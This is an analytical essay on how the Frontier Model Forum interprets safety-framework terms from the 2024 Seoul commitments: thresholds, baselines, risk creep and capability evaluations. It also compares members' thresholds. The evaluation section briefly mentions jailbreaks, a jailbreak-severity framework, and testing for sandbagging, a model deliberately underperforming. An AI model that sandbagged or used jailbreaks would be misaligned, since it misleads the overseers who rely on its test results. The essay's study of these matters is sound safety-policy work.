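# The Frontier Model Forum as an industry interpreter of safety terms

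## The Frontier Model Forum and the safety terms it writes about

The Frontier Model Forum ("the Forum") is a non-profit founded and funded by leading AI developers. It deals with frontier AI, meaning the most capable current general-purpose models, and with the most serious harms these models could make easier, namely attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Much of its published work explains safety terms, including what a "threshold" is, what belongs in an "evaluation", and which measures can serve as safeguards.

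These terms matter because developers have used them in public promises. In May 2024, around a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep its risks below thresholds they had set beforehand. How much this requires of them depends on what a threshold is and what it takes to stay below one, and the text largely leaves both open. All six of the Forum's members are among the sixteen, and they have been working out answers together through the Forum.

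### Members and mandates

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023. The earliest entry in the Forum's *Publications* list has the same date. Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024. When the Forum announced that they had joined, it described itself as the only industry-supported body devoted to the safety of frontier models.

The latest full list of the Forum's members comes from its executive director. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026) told a US House subcommittee on 4 June that the Forum had six member firms, including Meta. The Forum's *Membership* page had listed the same six a year earlier. A Forum release from November 2026 quotes five companies but not Meta. This is weak evidence that Meta has left, since the Forum's home page showed only its four founders in August 2026. Six is therefore the best available count, though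 it dates from June.

Meserole also told the subcommittee that the Forum falls under 501(c)(6), the US tax category for trade associations and business leagues, and has a policy against lobbying. It is small, with operating revenue of $3 million in the 2025 financial year, up from $2 million the year before, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*.

The Forum's annual report lists three mandates. One is to advance the science of frontier safety, mainly through the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million pot for outside research. One project the fund paid for is a 322-question test of whether a model can help troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. Another mandate is to share information among companies, governments and researchers. In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to tell one another about threats, worrying capabilities and vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks, which are reproducible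 techniques that unlock what a model's safeguards are meant to restrict. The third mandate is to "identify best practices and support standards development", which covers the Forum's work on the meaning of safety terms.

### What the Forum publishes

By the end of July 2026, the Forum had issued eighteen issue briefs, five technical reports, five public comments, one research update and one piece of testimony.

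An issue brief is short and usually covers a single concept. The first, in October 2023, was *What is Red Teaming?* (red teaming means attacking one's own system to find its faults). Eight of the eighteen titles contain the word "preliminary", "emerging" or "early". The technical reports began in April 2025 and give more detail on methods, such as how to test a model for a dangerous capability or check that a safeguard works. Public comments have the clearest status, since the Forum submits them in response to a government agency's request for views and the agency may ignore them.

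In November 2026 the Forum added a new type when it proposed a framework for rating jailbreaks by the capability they unlock, their scope and how easy they are to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). The Forum modelled it on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to score software flaws. Anthropic had published an early draft of its own jailbreak severity framework in July 2026, after working on it with partners in Glasswing, its cyber-defence programme. The Forum gave its framework a version number, so later versions will probably replace it.

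The Forum describes its technical reports modestly. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) gives its subject as "emerging industry practices" and sets out to record the known limitations of each. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) presents "current approaches" that will change as capabilities advance. It leaves open the choice of baseline, meaning the tools or earlier models used as a comparison to measure what a new model adds. On its home page, the Forum calls its overview of capability testing a "snapshot".

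That modesty is reasonable for methods only a year or two old, but it fits poorly with the purpose the Forum gave for the series. Introducing it in April 2025, the Forum wrote that harmonising the companies' approaches would establish "clear, consistent expectations for what constitutes adequate safety and security practices". A snapshot of current practice cannot establish such expectations, because saying what is adequate means judging whoever does less. Much of the Forum's writing falls somewhere between describing practice and judging it.

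### Safety frameworks and the Seoul promises

A safety framework is a developer's published policy for handling severe risks from its AI models. The developer names a danger, such as help with a biological weapon, and sets a threshold in advance, often a capability that would make the danger real. It then tests its models, and if one has reached the threshold, the developer adds safeguards or holds the model back. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic published the first such policy that September. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) records that by February 2026 every Forum member had a framework that covered advanced cyber threats.

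*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) turned the idea into a shared promise. The UK government published it online on 21 May 2024, and further organisations joined the original sixteen by February 2025. Of the eight voluntary commitments, I to V concern finding and managing risks, VI concerns accountability inside the company, and VII and VIII concern openness to outsiders. Each company also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France held in February 2025. That April the Forum counted twelve published frameworks. Ten came from the original sixteen signatories, including all six Forum members, and the other two came from NVIDIA and Magic, a smaller developer.

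Governments also planned to define some terms themselves. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that 27 nations at the same summit agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, including for when a model's capabilities could pose "severe risks" without appropriate safeguards.

### Where two honest companies could part

In Commitment II, the central promise, the companies agree to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". This wording comes from the unofficial copy in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

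Suppose two companies each build a model that can guide a biology student through most of the steps of growing a dangerous virus. Both companies are honest and test thoroughly.

The two companies may define "threshold" differently and both still keep their promises. A closing note to the commitments allows companies to define thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the setting in which people use the model, or other relevant factors. The first company has set its threshold at a capability, helping a novice to make a pathogen, and its model has crossed it. The second has set its threshold at a level of risk, the estimated chance of a mass-casualty attack. Because it lets only vetted laboratories use its model, it puts that chance very low and concludes that the model is still below the threshold.

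Or suppose both companies agree that their models have crossed the line, and each adds a filter that blocks dangerous answers. They could still disagree about whether the risk is "adequately mitigated". One company is satisfied when the filter stops the biology student. The other holds its model back until the filter can withstand trained attackers with a month to spend. The wording doesn't favour either standard.

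"Deemed" raises a different difficulty because it doesn't specify who decides. The companies agreed to take input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", which seems to leave the final decision to the company. Even then, it matters who within the company makes that decision. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparison of developers' safety practices, the Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group.

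This latitude is limited, because companies must explain how they arrived at their thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations. According to the closing note, it also "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". A threshold too vague for any test to show that a model had crossed it would break the promise on any interpretation. Two years after Seoul, the Future of Life Institute was still asking OpenAI to make its thresholds measurable and another developer to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones.

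### What a reading is

A reading is a statement of what an ambiguous term in a safety commitment requires in practice. For example, one reading of Commitment II would be that a safeguard is adequate only if outside experts have tried and failed to defeat it. A company that accepts this reading knows what it must do to meet the commitment, and critics know what to check.

The statement "most developers hire outside experts to attack their safeguards" describes what developers do, so a company that hires nobody has not broken a promise merely by being unusual. A technical standard defines a procedure or measurement precisely enough for an outsider to check whether something conforms, and it can be used even if nobody has promised to follow it. Security teams, for example, use CVSS whether or not the software's maker has made any commitment. A legal rule applies to a company whether or not the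 company agreed to it, and a court or regulator can enforce it. The Seoul commitments are voluntary, so interpreting them can only clarify what a company has volunteered to do.

The Forum's documents mix description with interpretation, sometimes within a sentence. *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a November 2024 issue brief, says that a commitment to act when a firm lacks effective safeguards is "present in all existing safety frameworks" and is "a key requirement" of the Seoul commitments. The first claim describes the frameworks and can be checked by reading them. The second interprets the Seoul commitments, and the presence of such a commitment in every existing framework does not prove that interpretation right.

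In Commitment V, the companies promise to "contribute to and take into account emerging best practice". If the Forum's briefs count as emerging best practice, its members have promised to consider documents that they produce together. The commitment does not show how much weight anyone actually gives the briefs.

### A first example: the components brief

The Forum published the components brief on 8 November 2024, three months before the frameworks were due, when only a handful of firms had written one. It drew on the commitments, members' existing frameworks and expert advice, and described the result as "a preliminary consensus among member firms". Footnotes link each of the five components to the Seoul text.

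| Component | Seoul commitments | What the Forum wants a framework to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | I | CBRN and cyber risks, and how the firm keeps its picture of them accurate |
| Capability and risk thresholds | II | Clear thresholds and the reasons for choosing them |
| Capability and risk assessment | I, II | When and how the firm tests, and how it decides that a model has reached a threshold |
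| Risk mitigation | III, IV, V | Safeguards for each threshold, and what the firm does without effective ones |
| Risk governance | VI, VII, VIII | Oversight, updates to the framework, and the part outsiders play |

The Forum added that other approaches might emerge "that also meet" the commitments. The word "also" implies that a company following the brief has done what it promised at Seoul, and that a company taking another approach does not fail merely by doing so. Lawyers would recognise this as a safe harbour, a course of conduct that counts as compliance but is not the only way to comply.

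The brief narrows the meaning of some terms. It defines "severe risks" as including, at a minimum, CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. The Forum mentioned increasingly autonomous systems as a possible further category but found no broad consensus on it. That soon changed, and by June 2025 *Frontier Mitigations* treated advanced autonomous behaviour as a primary domain alongside the other two. The brief leaves other decisions to the firm, such as how often to test. Its examples are every twofold, fourfold or sixfold increase in capabilities "on relevant dimensions", but it gives no method for telling when a capability has doubled.

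The Forum's most useful interpretation addresses a problem in Commitment IV, where companies promise to continue developing and deploying a model only if they judge that "residual risks", the risks left after safeguards are in place, would stay below the thresholds. This works for a threshold defined as an amount of risk, but it works badly for one defined as a capability, because even a very good filter on a model's answers leaves the underlying model as capable as before and therefore still above the threshold. The Forum treats the two cases separately. Above a capability threshold, a firm needs effective safeguards for capabilities of that level, and above a risk threshold, it needs safeguards that bring the risk back below the threshold. This reading is sensible and probably what the signatories meant, but for capability thresholds it depends on what counts as "effective", which the brief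 does not define.

The brief is weaker than Commitment IV on what a firm must do when it lacks effective safeguards. Commitment IV ends with a promise not to develop or deploy a model "at all" if nothing can keep its risks below the thresholds. In the brief, a firm without effective safeguards commits to "appropriate action such as restricting further development and public deployment" until it has them. Restricting is less than stopping, "such as" makes even restriction one option among several, and "public" leaves out a company's internal use of the model. A summary table in the same brief is firmer, with a commitment to pause development or public deployment if the remaining risks are too high. The looser sentence is defensible because the Seoul text reserves its outright ban for "the extreme" and a graded response suits lesser cases. But for the extreme case, in which no available safeguard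 can make a model's risks tolerable, the members' wording in November was weaker than what they had agreed to in May.

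## What the Forum takes a risk threshold to be

In its components brief, the Forum asked firms for clear thresholds but didn't explain in any detail what a threshold is. It took up that question in February 2025, the month the Seoul signatories' frameworks were due, in an issue brief titled *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. There it defines thresholds as "predefined notions of risk that indicate when additional action is warranted".

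Under this definition, reaching a threshold must lead to some action, but not necessarily a halt. The Forum wants the point fixed in advance because defences against a biological or cyber attack can take a long time to prepare, and a firm without a threshold is more likely to improvise. The Forum describes four kinds of threshold and calls only one of them a "risk threshold", so its use of the phrase is narrower than ordinary use.

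### Four kinds of threshold

A compute threshold is an amount of computing power used in training. It is easy to apply because developers can calculate it before training starts, and larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models. But better algorithms can now reach dangerous capabilities with less computing power, so a compute threshold can miss small dangerous models and leave evaluators testing many large harmless ones. The Forum considers it a first filter at best.

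A risk threshold is a limit on the estimated likelihood and size of a harm. Aviation regulators, for example, limit the probability of a catastrophic failure per flight hour, which they can do because they have good data on how aircraft fail. Nobody has comparable data for AI models, which may also fail in unfamiliar ways. Setting a risk threshold also requires stating how much harm, at what probability, is acceptable. The Forum wants a wide range of parties to discuss that before anyone sets a number.

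A capability threshold is defined by something a model can do, such as giving clear instructions for making a lethal and contagious pathogen. Developers can test for a capability more easily than they can estimate a risk. However, a capability threshold alone does not account for context. The same capability is more dangerous in a model that anyone can download than in one that only a few vetted laboratories use.

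With an outcome-based threshold, the developer first describes an intolerable outcome and the scenarios that could lead to it, then tests how far the model would help someone carry out one of those scenarios. Meta took this approach in its February 2025 framework. The approach ties the tests to real harms if the scenarios are realistic and complete, but such scenarios are hard to write.

The Forum favours capability thresholds, already the most common kind, as a compromise, because capabilities are more closely tied to harm than computing power is and easier to measure than risk. This is a good argument about measurement, but a company using capability thresholds must still decide how much risk is acceptable. If it sets the threshold at helping a novice make a pathogen, it has decided that lesser help is tolerable, without having to state a probability or a death toll. In its June 2025 report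 on risk taxonomy, the Forum accepted that companies cannot settle the acceptable level of risk on their own and that the decision needs public debate.

### What crossing a threshold triggers

In the same June report, the Forum found that safety frameworks typically use two thresholds in sequence. An "enabling capability threshold" is a capability that could make extreme harm possible if a firm released a model without further safeguards. An "acceptable training or deployment threshold" is the test the model must then pass, with its safeguards in place, before the firm trains it further or releases it.

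In the earlier example, a model can guide a biology student through growing a dangerous virus. The firm adds a filter and judges whether releasing the filtered model is acceptable. If it is, the firm releases the model even though it is still above the capability threshold. Otherwise, the firm holds it back.

The promise about residual risks in Commitment IV can be applied to the second threshold, but not to a capability threshold alone. The Forum's narrower meaning of "threshold" is helpful here.

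The test for release is much vaguer. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Amazon whether they "appropriately mitigate" it, and Microsoft whether they "effectively reduce" potential harms. The Forum quotes these phrases without choosing among them. It adds that the judgement combines the model's capabilities, the expected strength of the safeguards and society's ability to cope with an attack, but does not say how much each should count.

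The Forum is also lenient about what a firm must do at the capability threshold. In June 2025 it wrote that closer assessment and stronger protection are "potentially warranted" when a model crosses one. Its biosafety brief, published a month earlier, lists further assessment or further safeguards as the response. A firm whose model crossed the threshold could therefore run more tests without adding safeguards and still follow the Forum's reading.

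One reason for this leniency is that good instructions alone don't make a weapon, since an attacker also needs a laboratory and dangerous materials. But in the Seoul text firms promised adequate mitigation, which another round of tests does not provide. The Forum's capability thresholds are better understood as early warnings, so a firm that adopts them still needs a separate, stricter threshold to keep its Seoul promise.

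### The biosafety and cyber thresholds

In *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (May 2025), the Frontier Model Forum went beyond describing kinds of threshold and wrote out the wording for one. It had compared its six members' frameworks and found "slight variations" on a single idea. In its February 2026 report on cyber risks, the Forum found two more ideas that recur across the frameworks. It presents all three thresholds as "emerging industry consensus". Their operative words break down as follows.

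| Part | Biosafety | Cyber: help for non-experts | Cyber: autonomous attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | "human individuals or groups with limited scientific expertise" | "human individuals or groups with limited cybersecurity expertise" | Nobody, because the AI system carries out the attack |
| To do what | "obtain, produce, or deploy biological threats" | "conduct sophisticated cyberattacks" | "execute end-to-end cyberattacks without human intervention" |
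| By how much | "significantly enabling" | "significantly enabling" | The whole attack |
| Compared with what | "other available resources" | Not stated | Not stated |

The Forum narrows the meaning of "risk threshold" most when it specifies whom a model might help. Members fully agree only on measuring help to low-skilled people, and the biosafety threshold covers only that group. Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI also watch for help to trained experts, who might use a model to create something new and worse. The Forum mentions help to experts as a possible further threshold.

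Even so, "limited scientific expertise" could describe someone with no scientific training or someone with a general science degree, and a model might help one of them far more than the other. Google's threshold in May 2025 was more than a slight variation, because it concerned an actor's resources rather than expertise. Its "low-resourced actor" would include a trained virologist working alone with little money.

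The Forum observed that frameworks generally leave the most skilled and best-funded cyber attackers out of their thresholds, although these groups may be able to do the greatest harm. It suggested that they may gain less from AI tools in the short run. Microsoft's framework is an exception because it sets a threshold for a model that lets an expert, well-resourced attacker use new methods against hardened targets.

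The biosafety threshold covers help to obtain, produce "or" deploy a biological threat, so a model that is useful only for acquiring materials could cross it. Amazon's May 2025 version was much harder to reach because it required a model that would enable someone to produce "and" deploy a weapon.

The biosafety wording also sets no minimum for the harm. A toxin that can kill one person and a virus that can start a pandemic are both biological threats in ordinary English. The Forum presumably means only severe harms, since safety frameworks exist for severe risks, but its members don't agree on how bad a harm must be to count as severe. The Forum's June 2025 report gives tens of billions of dollars as an example of large-scale economic damage and notes that developers have no standard figure. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) puts the minimum at hundreds of billions of dollars in damage,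 or the death or grave injury of thousands of people.

The Forum words its cyber thresholds even less consistently. One concerns "sophisticated" attacks by non-experts, but the next part of the report restates this as "destructive" attacks, and an attack can easily be one without the other. The threshold for autonomous attacks changes more. It first requires a complete attack without human intervention, but the restatement requires only automating or scaling up "portions or the entirety" of one. A model that only writes and sends convincing phishing emails by the thousand would cross the threshold as restated but not as first worded.

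The Forum partly explains how much help is "significant". A model crosses the biosafety threshold when its assistance "meaningfully reduces the expertise, resources, or time" that a low-skilled attacker would traditionally need. A company therefore knows what to look for, since it can measure time and money, but not how large the reduction must be, because "meaningfully" is no more exact than "significantly".

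In the biosafety brief, the Forum acknowledged that developers must use their own judgement, that this makes companies difficult to compare, and that agreement on the word might be useful in future. It repeated the passage almost word for word in the cyber report nine months later. There it also raised a new question, which it left open, about how to weigh a little help to thousands of novices against a great deal of help to one attacker.

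For both domains, the Forum advises companies to combine several evaluations, because a single result will rarely be enough to show whether a model has crossed the threshold, but it doesn't specify which combination is sufficient.

### The baseline problem

Uplift is the difference *p* − *b*, where *p* is the share of novices who complete a harmful task with the new model and *b* is the share who complete it with the baseline. The model crosses the threshold if its uplift is at least *m*, the smallest difference that the company regards as significant. The Forum's reading does not specify *m* or *b*.

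An example with invented numbers shows how much the result depends on *b*. Suppose that 20% of novices succeed at a laboratory task with web search alone, 32% succeed with last year's model, and 36% succeed with the new one. The company has decided that an increase of 10 percentage points is significant.

| Baseline | Success with the baseline | Success with the new model | Uplift | Threshold crossed? |
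|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 20% | 36% | 16 points | Yes |
| Last year's model | 32% | 36% | 4 points | No |

The new model is the same in both rows. The company's choice of baseline alone decides whether it has crossed the threshold.

Both comparisons measure real effects. Of 1,000 novices, 360 succeed with the new model and 200 would have succeeded with only web search, so AI as a whole has added 160 successes. But if the company withholds the new model, the novices can go back to last year's and 320 will still succeed, so withholding it prevents only 40 successes.

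This assumes that last year's model will help novices. If its developer has added a working filter, novices with bad intentions can't get the model's help, and the fair comparison is again with web search. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it run), people can remove the safeguards, and the help remains available permanently. It is unclear from the Forum's phrase "other available resources" whether a model behind a filter counts as available.

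In its June 2025 report, the Forum describes the general problem as a choice between measuring against a fixed point in the past, such as the tools of 2023, and measuring against whatever exists when a company runs the test.

A moving baseline allows what the Forum calls "risk creep". If each of the next four models in the example adds another 4 points, the last brings novices to 52%, which is 32 points above web search, yet no model after last year's has beaten its predecessor by 10 points. An irresponsible company can also shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a dangerous model, which makes other companies' models look harmless by comparison. Small steps are also harder to detect. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need about 2,200 people in each group to detect the 4-point difference reliably, but only about 120 to detect the 16-point one.

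A fixed baseline prevents this creep, but the more the world changes after the chosen year, the less the comparison shows about what a new release would change. The Forum also objects that a company holding to an old standard could fall behind commercially against rivals with weaker safeguards, and it doubts that companies could maintain such a standard without an industry-wide or international agreement.

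The Forum's wording is ambiguous about whether the baseline is fixed. "Other available resources" suggests a moving baseline, while the expertise, resources or time "traditionally" required suggests a fixed one. Members also used different baselines when the Forum surveyed them in mid-2025. OpenAI compared its models with the tools of 2021 and Anthropic with the online resources of 2023. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta compared theirs with what was currently available, which for Meta included other companies' frontier models. If web search stands in for the tools of 2021, the new model in the example crosses OpenAI's threshold but can stay below Meta's at the same 10-point margin, and both companies could say they were applying the consensus.

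Part of the disagreement disappears once the two thresholds are separated. A fixed baseline is suited to deciding whether a model has become dangerous, because the answer shouldn't change when a competitor behaves badly, while a moving one is suited to later deciding whether holding the model back would do any good. OpenAI's framework roughly follows this division. It uses the 2021 baseline to decide whether a model has crossed the biological threshold, but it lets the company relax its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model without comparable safeguards. According to the Forum, OpenAI must first confirm that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

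The Forum described this arrangement without recommending it. It called the baseline an open question and mentioned one possibility, that developers commit to being at least as strict as the current industry standard and share enough about their safeguards to allow comparison. That would discourage participants from undercutting each other, but the industry standard could still fall if companies outside the arrangement lowered their own standards.

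### The thresholds three members use

The thresholds set by Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft show how far members' own thresholds match these readings. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, still used its two levels, High and Critical. The source for Microsoft's thresholds is the Forum's own compilations, which date from May 2025 for biology and January 2026 for cyber.

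| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help with a known biological threat | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Medium-skilled people at High, low-skilled people at Critical |
| How much help | "Significantly help" | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | "Meaningful uplift" at High, "significantly lowers the barriers" at Critical |
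| Baseline | None stated | Tools available in 2021 | Currently available tools, including open-weight models |
| Cyber | No threshold in the policy's table | Automated attacks or automated discovery and use of vulnerabilities at High, with harder targets at Critical | Help for low- to medium-skilled attackers at High, for low-skilled or expert attackers at Critical |

The biological thresholds resemble one another, which supports the Forum's claim of consensus about who gets help, but they differ in their consequences. For OpenAI, meaningful help to a novice is the lower of two levels, and the company must have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model externally. For Microsoft, help to a low-skilled person belongs to the highest level. A firm that adopted the Forum's wording would still have to decide which of these levels its model had reached.

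Anthropic's threshold has changed since the Forum recorded it. The May 2025 version used the online resources of 2023 as the baseline for measuring help, and assumed an attacker with funding and up to a year. The current threshold for known weapons includes neither the baseline nor the assumption about the attacker. It also requires help to create or obtain "and" deploy a weapon, where the earlier version had "or", and the weapon must have serious potential for catastrophic damage. Only the threshold for new kinds of weapon still has a fixed baseline, with the best AI models of 2023 given as an example.

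These changes make Anthropic's threshold harder to reach in one respect and less definite in another. Anthropic has also dealt with the baseline problem in a way the Forum did not suggest. If it justifies going ahead partly because other developers' models pose similar risks, it must publish a comparison with them and explain how this affected its decision. If the argument plays a major role, the chief executive, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must all approve the risk report. The policy still permits the comparison with the present that leads to risk creep, but makes it public and harder to use.

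Agreement is weaker on cyber. Neither of OpenAI's cyber thresholds mentions people with limited expertise. Anthropic had a cyber entry in the Forum's January 2026 table. But it rewrote its policy eleven days after the Forum published the report, and the threshold table in the July version has no entry for cyberattacks.

A model that lets an amateur disable a hospital's network, but needs the amateur to direct every step, crosses the Forum's threshold for non-experts and Microsoft's High level. It crosses OpenAI's threshold if it "removes existing bottlenecks" to scaling up attacks. The need for human direction doesn't rule this out, because OpenAI gives automation only as an example. Anthropic's policy has no threshold that applies to such a model.

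Some members have been much more exact about another danger, AI that speeds up AI research. The Forum's June 2025 report includes this under advanced autonomous behaviour but proposes no threshold. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can bring about a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep this up for several months. Anthropic looks for a doubling in the rate of progress that plausibly comes from automation. If a normal year multiplies the effective scale of AI training by 9, a year at double the rate multiplies it by 81. These definitions include a margin and a baseline, which the Forum's readings lack. But they are not easy to apply. Anthropic revised its definition in April and again in July 2026, and wrote that it had "proven difficult to operationalize".

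Under OpenAI's framework, if a model reaches the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI tested a model called Astra in August 2026 and announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold. It tightened its security and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements.

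OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, reported a two-week pause in one form of training for its latest models intended for release. The largest planned training run of that kind remained on hold while smaller runs continued. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold.

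OpenAI acted before it was certain, which is stricter than the Forum's advice requires. In February, Anthropic had faced similar doubt about whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold for AI research. It judged that the model had not, but wrote that ruling it out took assessments "more subjective than we would like", and published a report on the model's risks anyway (Anthropic, 2026).

OpenAI read "halt" more loosely than it read the threshold, since it stopped only the work that fell short of its new controls. That may have been sensible, and the framework arguably allows it once the company has specified the controls. The Forum's cyber report would not have required even this partial halt, because it treats a fully automated attack capability as a reason for "additional safeguards".

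## What the Forum counts as an adequate evaluation

OpenAI could apply its cyber threshold to Astra in August 2026 because it had tested the model's cyber capabilities. A threshold has no effect until somebody runs tests and judges the results, and a company that would rather not cross one has a reason to test lightly. Eight of the 23 briefs and technical reports in the Forum's publications list up to July 2026 deal mainly with testing. The Forum doesn't define an adequate evaluation in one place, so readers have to piece together its view from several of these publications.

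### The 2024 taxonomies

On 20 December 2024, the Forum published two briefs that classify safety tests. The general one, *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, sorts them by method and by objective.

| Type | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Method: benchmark | How does the model score on a fixed set of tasks, compared with other models? | Multiple-choice questions about virology |
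| Method: red-teaming exercise | What can a determined attacker get out of the model? | Experts play an attacker and press the model for help with a toxin |
| Method: controlled trial | Does access to the model change what people can do? | Two groups look for software flaws, one with the model and one without |
| Objective: maximal capability evaluation | How dangerous could the model be without safeguards? | Testers fine-tune an unguarded version and give it hacking tools |
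| Objective: safeguard evaluation | What harm is still possible with the safeguards on? | Testers try to make a filtered model help create a new pathogen |
| Objective: uplift study | How much does the model add to what people could do anyway? | One group has the model, the other only web search, and both attempt steps in making a pathogen |

Every test has a method and an objective, and the same method can serve different objectives. Red-teaming a model without safeguards measures its maximal capability, while red-teaming the finished product measures its safeguards, so the same model can look alarming in the first test and harmless in the second.

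When testers measure a model's maximal capability, the Forum lets them use every available tool but wants them to assume a particular attacker, such as a thief who has the model's weights but little computing power for fine-tuning. Safeguard evaluations rely mainly on clever prompting. The Forum recommends repeating them when a company changes the safeguards or the mix of training data, fine-tunes the model further, adds a tool or builds the model into a larger system.

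The Forum's companion taxonomy for biology keeps the three methods but replaces the objectives with four domains: general scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning, hazardous biological knowledge, and the ability to automate biological work. It divides hazardous knowledge into six steps, from having the idea for a weapon to amplifying the effects of its release. This makes gaps in testing easier to see, because a company that has tested whether a model helps people acquire materials has learned little about whether it helps them grow a virus.

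The biology brief also lists 18 public documents that describe or mention such tests. Twelve involved benchmarks, and seven of those used nothing else. Only six involved a controlled study, the one method that directly measures what people can do with a model.

Neither taxonomy sets a minimum. In the general brief, the Forum said it hoped to publish more soon on related topics such as the depth and frequency of testing. No later brief on its list is on that subject, although an April 2025 technical report covered part of it.

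### From threat model to decision

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) distinguishes an evaluation, which is a structured test, from a capability assessment. An assessment usually combines several evaluations with an analysis of the results to judge whether a model has a dangerous capability.

An evaluation begins with threat modelling, in which developers choose a danger, such as biological weapons, and work with specialists to write scenarios of how an attack could happen. The scenarios draw on past cases and forecasts of what models will be able to do, and they determine what the tests should measure. For example, if specialists think novices fail mainly at laboratory work, textbook questions will reveal little.

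Developers must also decide which models to assess. The Forum reports that some may exempt models trained with less than a set amount of computing power, unless the models are specialised, for example by being trained mainly on biological sequences. Developers also typically exempt models that they expect to stay well below the frontier on general benchmarks. The Forum accepts this screening as "sufficient evidence of lower risk". But if a model proves more capable than expected and monitoring during training doesn't detect this, the company could release it without anyone having tested it for dangerous capabilities.

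For the remaining models, the Forum describes three types of assessment.

A relative capability assessment compares a new model with one that the company has already evaluated. If the new model scores lower on biology benchmarks than a model the company judged safe without safeguards, the company infers that the new one is also safe without them. If the older model was safe only with particular safeguards, the company infers that a similar model is safe with the same ones. The assessment relies mostly on automated benchmarks and takes days.

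A bottleneck assessment tests a model for an ability that an attack requires. Suppose an attack has three independent steps, and a novice using the model has a 90% chance of succeeding at each of the first two but only a 2% chance at the third. The novice's chance of completing the attack is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.02, or about 1.6%, so the model's skill at the early steps hardly matters. But if another company's model raises the chance at the third step to 50%, a novice who uses both models succeeds about 40% of the time. The Forum lists this use of multiple models among the method's limitations, along with the possibility that the specialists picked the wrong bottleneck. It expects the tests to take between a few days and a couple of weeks for a model near a threshold.

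In a threat simulation assessment, people or the model act out a large part of an attack using safe substitutes. Novices might attempt a core sequence of laboratory steps with and without the model, or the model might try to find and exploit unknown flaws in a test network without human guidance. This is the most direct measure of risk and the most expensive. The Forum suggests that companies could run such studies periodically, instead of for each release, and apply the findings to representative models. The results can understate the risk if a small trial misses a real effect, or overstate it because participants are given a well-equipped laboratory that many attackers couldn't get.

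The Forum gives its most demanding advice on elicitation, which means bringing out everything a model can do. It recommends testing a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because ordinary safety training hides abilities that attackers could recover with a jailbreak or basic fine-tuning. It also advises testers to check for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and for test questions that have leaked into the training data. Testers should also leave a margin for techniques that outsiders will discover after release, or give the results an expiry date.

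Analysts must then decide what score is too high. One point of comparison in biology is a human expert. If a novice using the model performs well below a PhD-level virologist on key tasks, a developer may conclude that expertise remains a bottleneck. The Forum points out that this assumes risk becomes unacceptable only near expert level. That assumption is hard to reconcile with the biosafety threshold the Forum published three weeks later. A model crosses that threshold if it meaningfully reduces the expertise a low-skilled attacker needs, which it does by bringing a novice halfway to expert level.

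Most frontier developers keep their assessment teams separate from the teams that build the models. The Forum also describes a separation between the assessors and the person who decides whether to go ahead and who takes formal responsibility for the remaining risk. Separation gives the assessors some protection from the pressure to launch, but it doesn't protect the decision-maker, whom the Forum expects to balance safety against other priorities.

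The Forum acknowledges that it offers no detailed guidance on when capabilities become concerning enough to need more safeguards. The closest it comes to a test of adequacy is a remark that any method "that rigorously links evidence to safety conclusions may be equally valid". That is a reasonable standard for a young science, but the company applying it also judges whether its own reasoning is rigorous.

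### How small gains escape a relative assessment

The Forum considers relative assessments sufficient for many models that improve only a little. If such a model seems far from any threshold, the company may accept a modest gain over an earlier model without deeper tests. This becomes a problem when a company does it several times in a row.

Suppose a company could measure a dangerous capability on a scale with its threshold at 100. It fully assesses a model that scores 40 and treats a rise of up to 10 points as modest. If each later release scores 10 points higher than the one before, the sixth reaches the threshold even though every rise was modest. More generally, if the last fully assessed model scored *c* and each release adds *d* points, a model reaches the threshold *T* after (*T* − *c*)/*d* releases, and no single comparison with the previous release shows the total rise.

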